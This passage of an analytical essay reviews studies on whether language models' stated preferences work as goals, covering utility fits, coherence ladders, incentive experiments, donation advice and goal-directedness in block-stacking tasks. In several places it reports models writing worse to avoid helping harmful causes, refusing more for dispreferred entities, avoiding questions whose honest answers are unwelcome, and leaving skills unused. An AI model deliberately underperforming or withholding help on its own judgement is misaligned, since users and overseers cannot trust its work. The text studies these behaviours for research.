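Squared error is a natural way to illustrate the fit. Suppose a model gives the promotion a utility of 2 and the burnout a utility of 0. If it values hard work at 1.4 and not working hard at 0.4, setting r_good to 2 and r_bad to 0 reproduces all four utilities exactly. If it instead values hard work at 0.4 and not working hard at 1.4, no pair of rewards fits well. The best pair, r_good = 1.58 and r_bad = 0.38, predicts 1.22 for hard work and 0.62 for not working hard. The squared errors on the four states add up to 1.60.

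The fit has to include the end states. With only the two starting states, it would have two free rewards to match two utilities, so even the reversed model would fit perfectly, with r_good = −0.2 and r_bad = 1.8. It would then look like a competent planner who wants Bob to burn out, which is the ambiguity between opposite goals from the previous section. Including the end states removes this ambiguity by assuming that the model's stated utilities for them are correct. A model that gives all four states the same utility also fits perfectly, so a low loss is informative only if the model assigns clearly different utilities to the two end states.

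The size of the error reveals little about a model's reasoning, as two more cases show. A model that has learned only that people approve of hard work might rate it at 1.2 and the alternative at 0.5. Another model might weigh the ends perfectly but also assign hard work itself a utility of −0.5. The value function has no term for that utility, so the fit treats it as an error.

| How the model rates the starting states | Hard work | No hard work | Squared error at best fit |
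|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the ends by their probabilities | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Goes by how people usually speak of hard work | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Weighs the ends correctly but dislikes hard work | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Has the two the wrong way round | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.60 |

The model that does no planning scores better than the planner that assigns negative utility to hard work itself. A low loss therefore shows that a model's ratings of causes and effects agree in direction, but not how the model produced those ratings.

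### Reasoning or association

The main objection to taking the instrumentality result as evidence of planning is that learned associations could also produce it. People write approvingly about studying, saving and exercise, largely because these tend to lead to good things. A model that has learned how favourably people speak of each state would give high utilities to the causes of good outcomes without reasoning from ends to means. More capable models presumably learn these associations more accurately, which would also explain the trend with scale.

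The loss stays high when the causal links are unrealistic, but whether this control rules out learned association depends on what the models saw. If they only rated the four states and never saw the probabilities, their ratings would be the same in both conditions, and only the probabilities used in the fit would change. In the example, keeping the utilities at 1.4 and 0.4 and swapping the probabilities gives an error of 1.60 again. The control would then show that the fit can fail and that the models' ratings match the normal course of events. This would rule out the possibility that capable models score well merely because their answers are less noisy, but not the possibility that they learned their ratings by association, since those ratings would also match the normal course of events.

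If the models saw the probabilities, the control is evidence against planning. A model told that Bob has a 20% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 70% chance if he doesn't should value working hard at 0.4 and not working hard at 1.4. Fitting with these unrealistic probabilities would then give zero error. A high loss would mean that the models kept their usual ratings instead of reasoning from the stated probabilities, perhaps because they disbelieved them.

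Another result from the same paper makes association more plausible. The utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. They argue that utilities have far more structure than a simple bias, which makes utility-maximising behaviour possible. But a detailed ranking, like the football fan's ranking of clubs, can come from other people's opinions without being a goal.

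One defence of the immature-planner reading is that competent agents don't recalculate the value of every means either. Most people who approve of saving money don't think through its consequences each time, and we still say that they value it as a means. Reinforcement learning agents also often consult a learned estimate of value without looking ahead. A language model could similarly have goals and a stored sense of what serves them. But its stored ratings may come from other people's goals. They would show what the model values as a means to its own goals only if they changed when those goals or its causal beliefs changed. If the models were shown the probabilities in the control, the result suggests that the ratings don't change in this way.

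This experiment also measures only stated preferences, for both ends and means, since the model is only asked whether it would prefer a world in which Bob works hard. Even a perfect score would show only that a model evaluates means sensibly, and it could do so without using those evaluations when it acts.

### Lotteries and open-ended choices

Two other tests in the paper are somewhat less exposed to the association objection. In one, Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and compared them with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. A lottery, like a means, makes certain outcomes more or less likely, but the text gives the probabilities, so the model only has to combine them with its utilities. The average error fell steeply as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87.

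This is better evidence of the calculation that a planner needs, because human writing is unlikely to contain a settled opinion about arbitrary combinations of prizes. It isn't conclusive, since a model that ignores the percentages and rates every lottery halfway between its prizes would be exactly right about a 50–50 lottery. Only lotteries with uneven odds can show whether a model uses the percentages. The trend was weaker (−0.68) when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates. Association could again explain most of this result, since people who write favourably about a party tend to write favourably about its candidates.

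The difference between these results and the instrumentality result fits the medical study in the previous section, where models decided more consistently once the prompt included their own probability estimate.

In the other test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The researchers counted how often a model named the option with its highest elicited utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and this rate had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU scores.

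A score of 60% is well above chance if there are more than a few options, and the misses don't necessarily show that the model is ignoring its ranking. If a model's two favourite paintings differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, the Thurstonian formula predicts that the higher-ranked one will win only 69% of direct comparisons. The result shows that the ranking isn't limited to questions answered with A or B. However, the painting is an end, and the model isn't choosing how to save it, so the test doesn't measure whether preferences for ends carry over to means. Models may also be naming the painting people write about most, in both formats.

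### Whether utilities over ends are stable

All of these tests assume that a model has a fairly stable utility for each end. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) disputes this. It cites the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that a utility function can always be fitted to a fixed set of choices but may not predict new ones. The random baseline partly answers this argument, because utilities fitted to random answers failed to predict choices left out of the fit. But those choices involved the same outcomes as the ones in the fit, whereas *Incoherent Values?* changed the outcomes.

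Their test assumes that a model that prefers A to B should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the Utility Engineering experiments and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing one property, such as the severity of a recession. Human reviewers and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the resulting seven-step ladders, and 100 of 146 passed. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times per pair. For a given ladder and comparison statement, the share of times the model picks the ladder version should never fall from one step to the next.

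On average, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could therefore usually identify the better version, but their choices often didn't reflect that ranking when they compared each version with something else. The table shows the pass rates for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

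| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, including the GPT-5.4 models, which improved a lot. This favours the view that some incoherence is a failure of performance, which more reasoning can reduce. Size did not help in the same way. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale, although they note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes comparisons by size hard to interpret.

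Their main measure is very strict, which probably exaggerates the conflict with the earlier results. Each sequence has six steps, and a model fails if it makes even one reversal, of any size. A model that avoided reversals on 92% of steps, independently, would pass only 61% of sequences. Chance can also cause reversals. If a model picked each of two neighbouring versions half the time, in 20 independent trials each, it would pick the better version less often than the other about 44% of the time. The researchers used a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers mostly identical, so chance should have a smaller effect than this.

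The measure can also be too lenient. A model that always prefers the comparison statement, however good the ladder version becomes, produces a flat sequence, which passes because it never reverses. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and only 58.0% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning passed 25.3% of the time, but 86.1% of its sequences had such a trend. A flat sequence is reasonable when the comparison is between a slightly better salary and a terminal illness, so neither model is clearly less coherent.

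Ajayi and colleagues also found that models did much better on life and species than on religion or personal freedom. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data, and describe current preferences as "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuation. This is close to the absent-goal reading. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, since there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

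If the utilities of outcomes are unstable, the utilities predicted for means will be unstable too. In the worked example, V(A) − V(B) is 0.5 times the difference between the utilities of the two outcomes. If the good outcome has a utility of 2 in one set of comparisons and 1 in another, while the bad one stays at 0, the predicted probability of choosing A falls from 84% to 69%. If the two outcomes are close in utility, a shift of this size can reverse the prediction. A researcher who took the utilities from one set of comparisons and tested choices among means in another could then record a means-ends gap even though the planner had made no mistake.

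Preferences are much more reliable between outcomes that are far apart in utility, like Bob's promotion and his burnout, and between outcomes that the model has compared directly. The instability is therefore a bigger problem for precise claims, such as how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another, than for the direction of the preferences in the instrumentality test. But it is also a problem for the immature-planner reading, because poor planning can't explain inconsistent choices between outcomes unless comparing outcomes is itself a skill that models have only partly learned.

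### Whose utilities they are

Even stable utilities might not belong to the model in the way a goal would. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mostly survived changes to the prompt, including translation into six other languages, typing errors, different option labels and long, irrelevant software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), however, reports that a model's deployment context changes which countries it prefers. Both findings could hold if a model's utilities shift with the role it is playing but not with changes that leave the question the same.

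Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts don't fix a baseline for comparing outcomes, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a low utility. A similar problem could affect the instrumentality test, since saying that Bob works hard adds no information if the model already assumes he does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives the utilities a common reference point by including "no change" among the outcomes and fixing its utility at zero, although models may still differ in what they assume the unchanged world is like.

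One of the paper's experiments unintentionally supports the absent-goal reading. To map political views, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and elicited utilities in the usual way. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The procedure produced sensible, distinct sets of utilities for people whose goals the model presumably doesn't have. The utilities a model gives without a named role might likewise describe a character, a helpful assistant with conventional opinions, rather than goals of its own.

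One could reply that the assistant is different because it is the character users normally deal with. If its utilities consistently guided the model's actions, calling them part of a role would do little to reassure the people affected. That is a fair reply, but it depends on the utilities guiding action, and the experiments here measured only models' answers about the states described to them.

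## Whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer

If a model's elicited utilities are goals, it should do better work when good work brings about an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, June 2026) tested this directly and found no improvement. Other researchers have found that models' preferences do predict some behaviour, particularly the advice they give and the tasks they choose.

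### The incentive experiment

Zhou and Ackerman used the seven newer models from the previous section, whose fitted utilities had predicted held-out choices well. In three of the four domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, and models almost always gave a higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, nationality or animal species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies.

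They then paired an outcome from the top third of a model's ranking with one from the bottom third. For DeepSeek V3.2, the top of the species ranking included saving 60 humans and saving 60 giraffes, and the bottom included saving one jellyfish. The model did each writing task twice, once for each outcome, with prompts that were otherwise identical. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund the outcome if the model's entry was the best. The tasks were to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, translations from Chinese into English, and incident postmortems, which explain what went wrong in a technical failure.

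Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. They read each pair in both orders and could call a tie. There were 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. The win rates exclude the 4,535 pairs on which the panel tied.

A null result would mean little if nothing could change the quality of the writing, or if the judges couldn't detect a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

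- Effort. In both prompts, success would fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but one prompt also urged the model to do its very best.
- Role. The outcome was again the children's hospital. One prompt told the model that it was "world-class" at the task, and the other that it was "skilled".
- Harm. In one prompt, success would fund something harmful. The other described a competition with no sponsor and no outcome.

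The table gives the share of decisive comparisons won by the first-named side.

| Comparison | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility v. low-utility outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Effort instruction v. none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" v. "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
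| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Effort instructions reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the world-class role in 10, and high-utility outcomes in none. The result for high-utility outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because each combination had only about 138 decisive pairs and, after correction for 28 tests, needed a win rate of roughly 63% to count as a reliable improvement. The overall average of 51.2% is better evidence, because its interval allows only a small effect.

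The texts also changed more with effort instructions than with the utility of the outcome. Effort instructions made essays about 17 words longer and postmortems about 66 words longer, with more rare words, and another model rated the essays' arguments as deeper. Swapping a low-utility outcome for a high-utility one changed essay length by 0.3 words and postmortem length by 1.6 words.

Pairs with larger differences in utility showed little more of an effect, which is some evidence against the explanation that the outcomes weren't far enough apart. Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of a high-side win by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The upper end of that interval would still allow a modest effect across the full range of nearly four units, and the tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman traces that rate to the policies,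 where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, and not better for those they ranked high. Models wrote no better when offered the chance to save 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

### Why poor planning is a weak excuse

In many planning tests, a model has to work out what its options lead to, and a mistake at any step could hide a goal. It is hard to think of a means-ends problem with fewer steps than this one, because the prompt states that the best entry brings about the outcome. The models only have to write better, and they can, since a few sentences of encouragement are enough to improve their writing.

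Even so, a competent planner with real goals would not necessarily write better for the high-utility outcome. Let U(o) be the utility of an outcome compared with nothing happening, let ΔP be the increase in the chance of winning that comes from trying harder, and let c be the cost of the extra effort. Trying harder is worthwhile if

ΔP × U(o) − c > 0

Judging by the effort comparison, trying harder in a contest between two entries raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 77%, so ΔP is 0.27. Suppose the high outcome is worth 2.5 and the low one 0.3, a difference close to the average in the experiment. The expected gains from trying harder are then 0.68 and 0.08. If the extra effort has a disutility of 0.3, the model should try harder only for the high outcome. If the disutility is zero, it should try harder for both, because saving one jellyfish is still better than saving none. If the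 disutility is 1, it should try harder for neither. A perfect planner would therefore put equal effort into both outcomes in the last two cases, producing a null result.

The effort comparison counts against the explanation that effort is no burden to the models. In the prompt without encouragement, they wrote noticeably worse than they could, even though success would have funded healthcare for children. It is also hard to believe that effort is a large burden, because the extra effort in an essay came to about 17 words and some better arguments, while the high-utility outcomes included saving up to 1,000 lives.

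We can also estimate how much influence the null result leaves room for. If a model either makes the extra effort or doesn't, the expected win rate for the high side is

0.5 + 0.27 × (p_high − p_low)

where p_high and p_low are the chances that it makes the effort for each outcome. The upper end of the observed interval, 53.6%, implies that the better outcome raises this chance by at most 13 percentage points. This is rough, because it ignores ties and treats effort as all or nothing. A very noisy planner could have an effect that small, but a planner that reliably applied its goals to an easy problem could not.

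Defenders of the immature-planner reading could also argue that a model may not know that its ordinary writing falls short of its best, or may be unable to raise its effort unless prompted to. People learn from experience what trying harder feels like and what it achieves, but a language model may have no equivalent. This would be a gap in its ability to use means, though an odd one, because models can explain how to improve an essay. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with written reasoning turned on, which gave the models a chance to notice what was at stake and plan for it, and the result was still null.

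### Objections to the null result

The models had room to improve on the ordinary children's hospital prompt, which lost to the effort instruction 77% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also compared high-utility outcomes directly with that ordinary prompt, and the high-utility side won 48.6% of the time, which is no gain. This rules out the simple form of the most obvious objection, that the models were already writing as well as they could.

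However, "try harder" may work partly by changing how the model interprets the task. A request for the strongest possible essay can suggest that the user wants something longer and more elaborate, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. The ordinary essay might then have been the model's best attempt at what it thought the user wanted. This explanation fits translation less well, since a translator has little freedom to elaborate. Effort instructions still made translations more fluent, but the win rate was only 61.8%. The answer to the ceiling objection mostly holds, though the room for improvement may be smaller than 77% suggests.

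The objection is much stronger for standard benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a high-utility outcome, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with no incentive. Ackerman says that strong encouragement did not raise scores on this benchmark either, which is why the two researchers switched to writing tasks. The null results on benchmarks therefore add little evidence.

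It is harder to rule out that the models disbelieved the offers, since a sponsor is not very likely to reward a good translation by saving one jellyfish. Ackerman points out that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. This is weak evidence of belief, because a model could react to a harmful description without believing it. Ackerman also reports that two other models read the written reasoning and found acceptance of the scenario much more often than suspicion. This is better evidence, but it covers only the runs with reasoning, and a model can doubt a scenario without writing the doubt down. If the models did disbelieve the offers, the null result would be weak evidence for either reading.

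Another objection is that developers train models to give good answers whoever benefits, and this training may have stopped models' preferences from affecting how well they write. Quality does change with instructions about effort and role, but it could still be unaffected by the stakes. One could test whether preferences affect quality in models trained only to continue text. Ackerman agrees that this would be interesting but sees no reason to expect such models to act on their preferences more. Nobody seems to have run the test, so the objection stands. But even if it is right, a preference that training has disconnected from a model's writing is not functioning as a goal when the model writes, though it might do so elsewhere.

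The study also has no human baseline. Ackerman says that one was beyond the project's budget and that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. That is right about the narrow conclusion that these outcomes did not make the models write better. But Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that elicited preferences are not "desires" of the kind that motivate living creatures, and the human comparison matters for that claim. People entering an essay competition might not write detectably better to save 60 giraffes than to save one, and we would not conclude that they don't care about giraffes. If people did write better, the models' null result would be much stronger evidence that their preferences are not desires of this kind. The study also leaves out the strongest models because of their cost.

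### What the harmful outcomes show

In the study, only harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing. If models write worse in order to avoid helping a harmful cause, they can use effort as a means, which makes it more surprising that high-utility outcomes did not improve their writing. The formula above allows for this asymmetry, because a planner gains by doing badly when an outcome is worse than nothing, even if effort carries no penalty.

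But the effect could also be a weaker version of a refusal. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. One of Ackerman's examples is research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write at all, and the researchers removed those responses before the comparison. The remaining responses still came from models that had just read the kind of text that often leads to refusal. A trained reaction to such text could make a response shorter and more guarded, even if the outcome of winning had no influence on it.

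The changes in the writing fit this fairly well. Essays became about 15 words shorter and grant abstracts about 20, and the abstracts were weaker on risk and measurable impact. The effect also varied by task. It was large for grant abstracts and small for translations, and the intervals for essays and postmortems included 50%. A model trying to lose the competition would have had the same reason to do so in all four tasks, though some kinds of writing may be easier to spoil.

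The comparison can't separate a real aversion to the outcomes from a trained reaction, because the two prompts differ in wording as well as in consequences. A better control would describe the same harm in neutral language, or use alarming words for a harmless outcome, such as destroying a stock of biological weapons. The researchers also didn't elicit utilities for the harmful outcomes, so we don't know whether the writing got worse in proportion to how much a model disliked them. The low-ranked policies come closest to such evidence, since the models ranked those themselves, but they included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, which developers also train models to handle carefully. A trained reaction seems more likely, but a real aversion remains possible.

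### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a closer link between preferences and behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 entities that a user might donate to. The researchers first asked each model to choose between every pair of entities. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give the money to.

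The model's advice closely followed its preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 between the two orderings. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the recommended amounts correlated with the model's ranking at 0.80 to 0.91.

The wording of the prompts makes this result weaker evidence that models have goals. The preference question asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and the user dividing the $100,000 wanted more to go to the more useful entities, so both prompts asked about merit. A model with no goals of its own should give matching answers to both if it had learned what people say about each entity.

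Refusals are more interesting because the user didn't ask for them. Slama and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a usable recommendation, and all five models refused more often when they ranked an entity low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Refusals rose especially steeply when both entities ranked low. The models may have been withholding help from causes they disliked. They may also have refused because neither option looked like a good answer, or because the entities were controversial, which would both lower their ranking and make refusal more likely.

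To test performance, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user explained that a correct answer would win $1,000, which would go to a named entity. This is close to the incentive experiment, except that a right answer replaces good writing. The results were mixed:

- Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. The effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.
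- Model D leaned the other way. Its correlation was −0.24 on the main set of questions, which missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, and −0.29 on a second set, which met it.
- Models A and E showed no reliable relationship.

Slama and colleagues also tested the models on longer tasks with tools, using 53 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 16 security challenges from Cybench. Success would again benefit one of a model's five favourite or five least favourite entities. They found no reliable difference between the two groups for any model, but caution that they had too little data to detect small effects.

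The two studies mostly agree about performance. The small effects in Models B and C show that a preference can affect the quality of an answer, but half a percentage point is a very small effect for a goal to have on a task the model performs anyway. Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may suppress preferences, in which case they could reappear where that training is weaker, or the preferences may be learned associations that never had much influence on behavior. The researchers think their results probably reflect learned associations. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, so their experiments provide little evidence about what a model would do if it reasoned more.

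### Choosing and doing tasks

A reader of Zhou and Ackerman's work objected that earlier research, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), had already found preferences that drive behaviour. The researchers in that earlier study asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the models chose one of two tasks to carry out. Where a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The researchers stopped each model before it began the chosen task, without having warned it.

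When the models did the tasks individually, higher motivation also correlated with better overall performance, as rated by GPT-4o, at between 0.33 and 0.41. But the tasks included counting to a billion, physical actions that no language model can perform, and illegal or unethical requests. A model that reports low motivation for an impossible task, and then does it badly, may only be predicting its own failure. Ackerman makes much the same reply, which is convincing for the correlations, and adds that his experiment kept the task constant and changed only the outcome.

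It is less convincing for another part of the study, in which Nahum and colleagues did keep the task constant and added a sentence about motivation. Given two tasks, models picked the one that came with a promise of $1,000 81% of the time on average, but they picked a task only 12.5% of the time when the added sentence said that effort on it would be futile. The promise of money had uneven effects on the quality of their work. A threat of losing money led to better work than the promise did in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and it made every model's answers longer.

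So mentioning a consequence can make a model write more, but this doesn't connect effort to preferences. Nahum and colleagues did not measure how much the models value money, and a language model has no obvious use for $1,000. In human writing, large sums go with work that matters, so the sentence may signal importance, much like "world-class" in the incentive experiment. The futility sentence goes further, since stating that there is no point in trying hard is close to an instruction not to.

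*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about choice, because the 20 models it tested had to start on whichever of two tasks they chose. Their choices were consistent. Among 200 questions written by Quora users or in their style, the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was usually large enough for the favourite to win 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. In another experiment, they chose between doing a given amount of a task and doing twice as much. They were usually more likely to choose the smaller amount when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

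This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering. In the notation used above, it looks like a cost of effort, which is another reason to doubt that this cost is zero. But the cost seems to depend on the kind of work and may be little or nothing for creative writing, so the result doesn't explain why models held back on essays.

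Wang and colleagues show that models have stable dispositions that govern what they do, which we wouldn't expect if their preferences existed only in answers to hypothetical questions. But a model that picks a task it prefers and then does it hasn't chosen a means to an end, because there is no causal step between preferring the task and doing it. Similarly, a person who reliably picks crosswords over filing has a preference about how to spend an hour, but this doesn't tell us whether they would do some filing to get something else they wanted.

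### Why advice follows preferences and effort does not

When a user asks where to donate, the model has to judge which entity is better and say so. In the incentive experiment, it writes about an unrelated subject, and the prompt includes an instruction not to mention the competition. The outcome can therefore make a difference only if the model's judgement that it is good leads the model to write better. Helpfulness training gives a model plenty of practice at judging what is good when a user asks, but presumably very little at adjusting its work to fit its own view of who benefits.

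The absent-goal reading predicts this division. If elicited utilities record judgements, they should show up in tasks that call for a judgement, but not in tasks where the outcome depends only on how well the model does something else. On the immature-planner reading, models have yet to learn to connect effort to outcomes, and the small effects on BoolQ might be early signs of that connection. But Model D fits this reading badly. Its donation advice followed its preferences with a correlation of 0.98, yet on BoolQ it was slightly less accurate for the entities it preferred and refused more often to answer on their behalf. A weak planner that wanted to benefit those entities might often fail to help them, but it should not have done worse for them than for entities it liked less.

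## Whether models use the skills they have for goals they are given

The null result on effort is hard to interpret without knowing how fully models use their abilities for any goal. Goals assigned in a prompt provide a comparison because they don't have to be inferred. If models leave skills unused even when pursuing these goals, their failure to try harder for outcomes they prefer looks less specific to those outcomes. If they pursue assigned goals well, that failure needs another explanation.

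### Separating a skill from its use

A low score on a task can mean that a model lacks the skills or that it has them and doesn't use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing each skill on its own. They then compute how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare this with what it actually does:

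GD = (E[R_model] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

Each E[R] is an average score on the task. R_model is the model's score, R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_full is the best score possible with the model's level of skill. A GD (goal-directedness) of 1 means the model uses its skills fully, and 0 means it scores no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's skills.

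In a hypothetical example, the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give 15.0 cm on average. Model X measures blocks well enough to reach 17.2 cm but only reaches 16.1 cm, so its GD is 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5. Model Y measures badly enough that it could reach only 16.0 cm, but it does reach that height, so its GD is 1.0 / 1.0 = 1. Model Y is therefore more goal-directed than model X, even though its towers are shorter.

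### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sets of three, four or five virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, comparing one reading of each identifies the taller block only about 67% of the time, but comparing the averages of 16 readings raises this to about 96%. The researchers told the model in the prompt that repeated measurements would help.

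To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that estimates every block's height with errors the same size as the model's and stacks the two that seem tallest. R_full is the average height of the simulated towers.

The other tasks worked similarly. One gave the heights and asked for two towers as close in height as possible, which requires comparing up to 15 arrangements. Another also required the model to build the towers. During that task, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

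No model clearly used its skills fully on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could be due to sampling error. But several models used their skills fully when they only had to work out the best arrangement.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

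Taking fewer readings can be sensible, because an obviously short block doesn't need a second reading. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. But most models did not arrange the blocks as well as their measuring skill allowed, so skipping unnecessary readings can't explain the whole drop.

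The length of the conversation cannot explain the shortfall either. Models often get worse as a conversation grows, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the steps themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The shortfall also extended beyond measuring. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they had to choose the arrangement and then build it.

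The researchers also changed the system prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with the encouragement, it did far worse than its measuring skill allowed. As in the incentive experiment, the encouragement may have worked partly by changing how the model understood the request.

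### How much the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues stress that the models they tested are not fully goal-directed, even on tasks with at most five blocks. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts the scores at over 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and over 70% for GPT-4, and calls the measure mostly saturated. Both descriptions are fair. The best models had little room left to improve, so the tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed.

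The scores may also be too high. R_full depends on a model's performance on single-skill tasks, and the model might not use its full ability there either. If it takes three readings of each block whether measuring is the whole task or only a part, its GD will be close to 1, even though it could have taken thirty. Everitt and colleagues assume, plausibly, that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, but the measure can only detect a drop in effort between the two. They also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models.

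The models might also have planned poorly because they didn't know how the skills fit together, which would lower GD just as unused skill does. The researchers judged from the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best. In one clear case, Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should take more readings but didn't.

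The study can't settle why this happens. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, an aim that Everitt and colleagues point out conflicts with careful measuring. In the notation used earlier, each reading would then have a cost c. When measuring is the whole task, every reading makes the answer more accurate. In the tower task, a reading only helps if it changes which blocks the model picks, so a model with a fixed cost per reading would stop sooner. It would seem not to be applying itself, even though it was consistently trading off the assigned goal against a trained one.

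The models ranked in a fairly stable order across the four tasks. The order was similar in a test of persistence, in which a half-built tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models were an exception. This suggests that the measure captures something general about a model and not a quirk of one prompt, but every test used the same block world.

The model versions date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Later research has used other methods. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares an agent in a grid world with an optimal policy.

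### Acting on a correct diagnosis

Newer models have been tested on a harder problem, in which the model has to infer what is going on before it can act. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The model's costs depend on six conditions it can't observe, including port congestion, a supplier's health and the state of a canal. Each week the model sees noisy signs of these conditions, places an order and has to write down its reasons.

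Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs the importer $20. A model that recognises a problem early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

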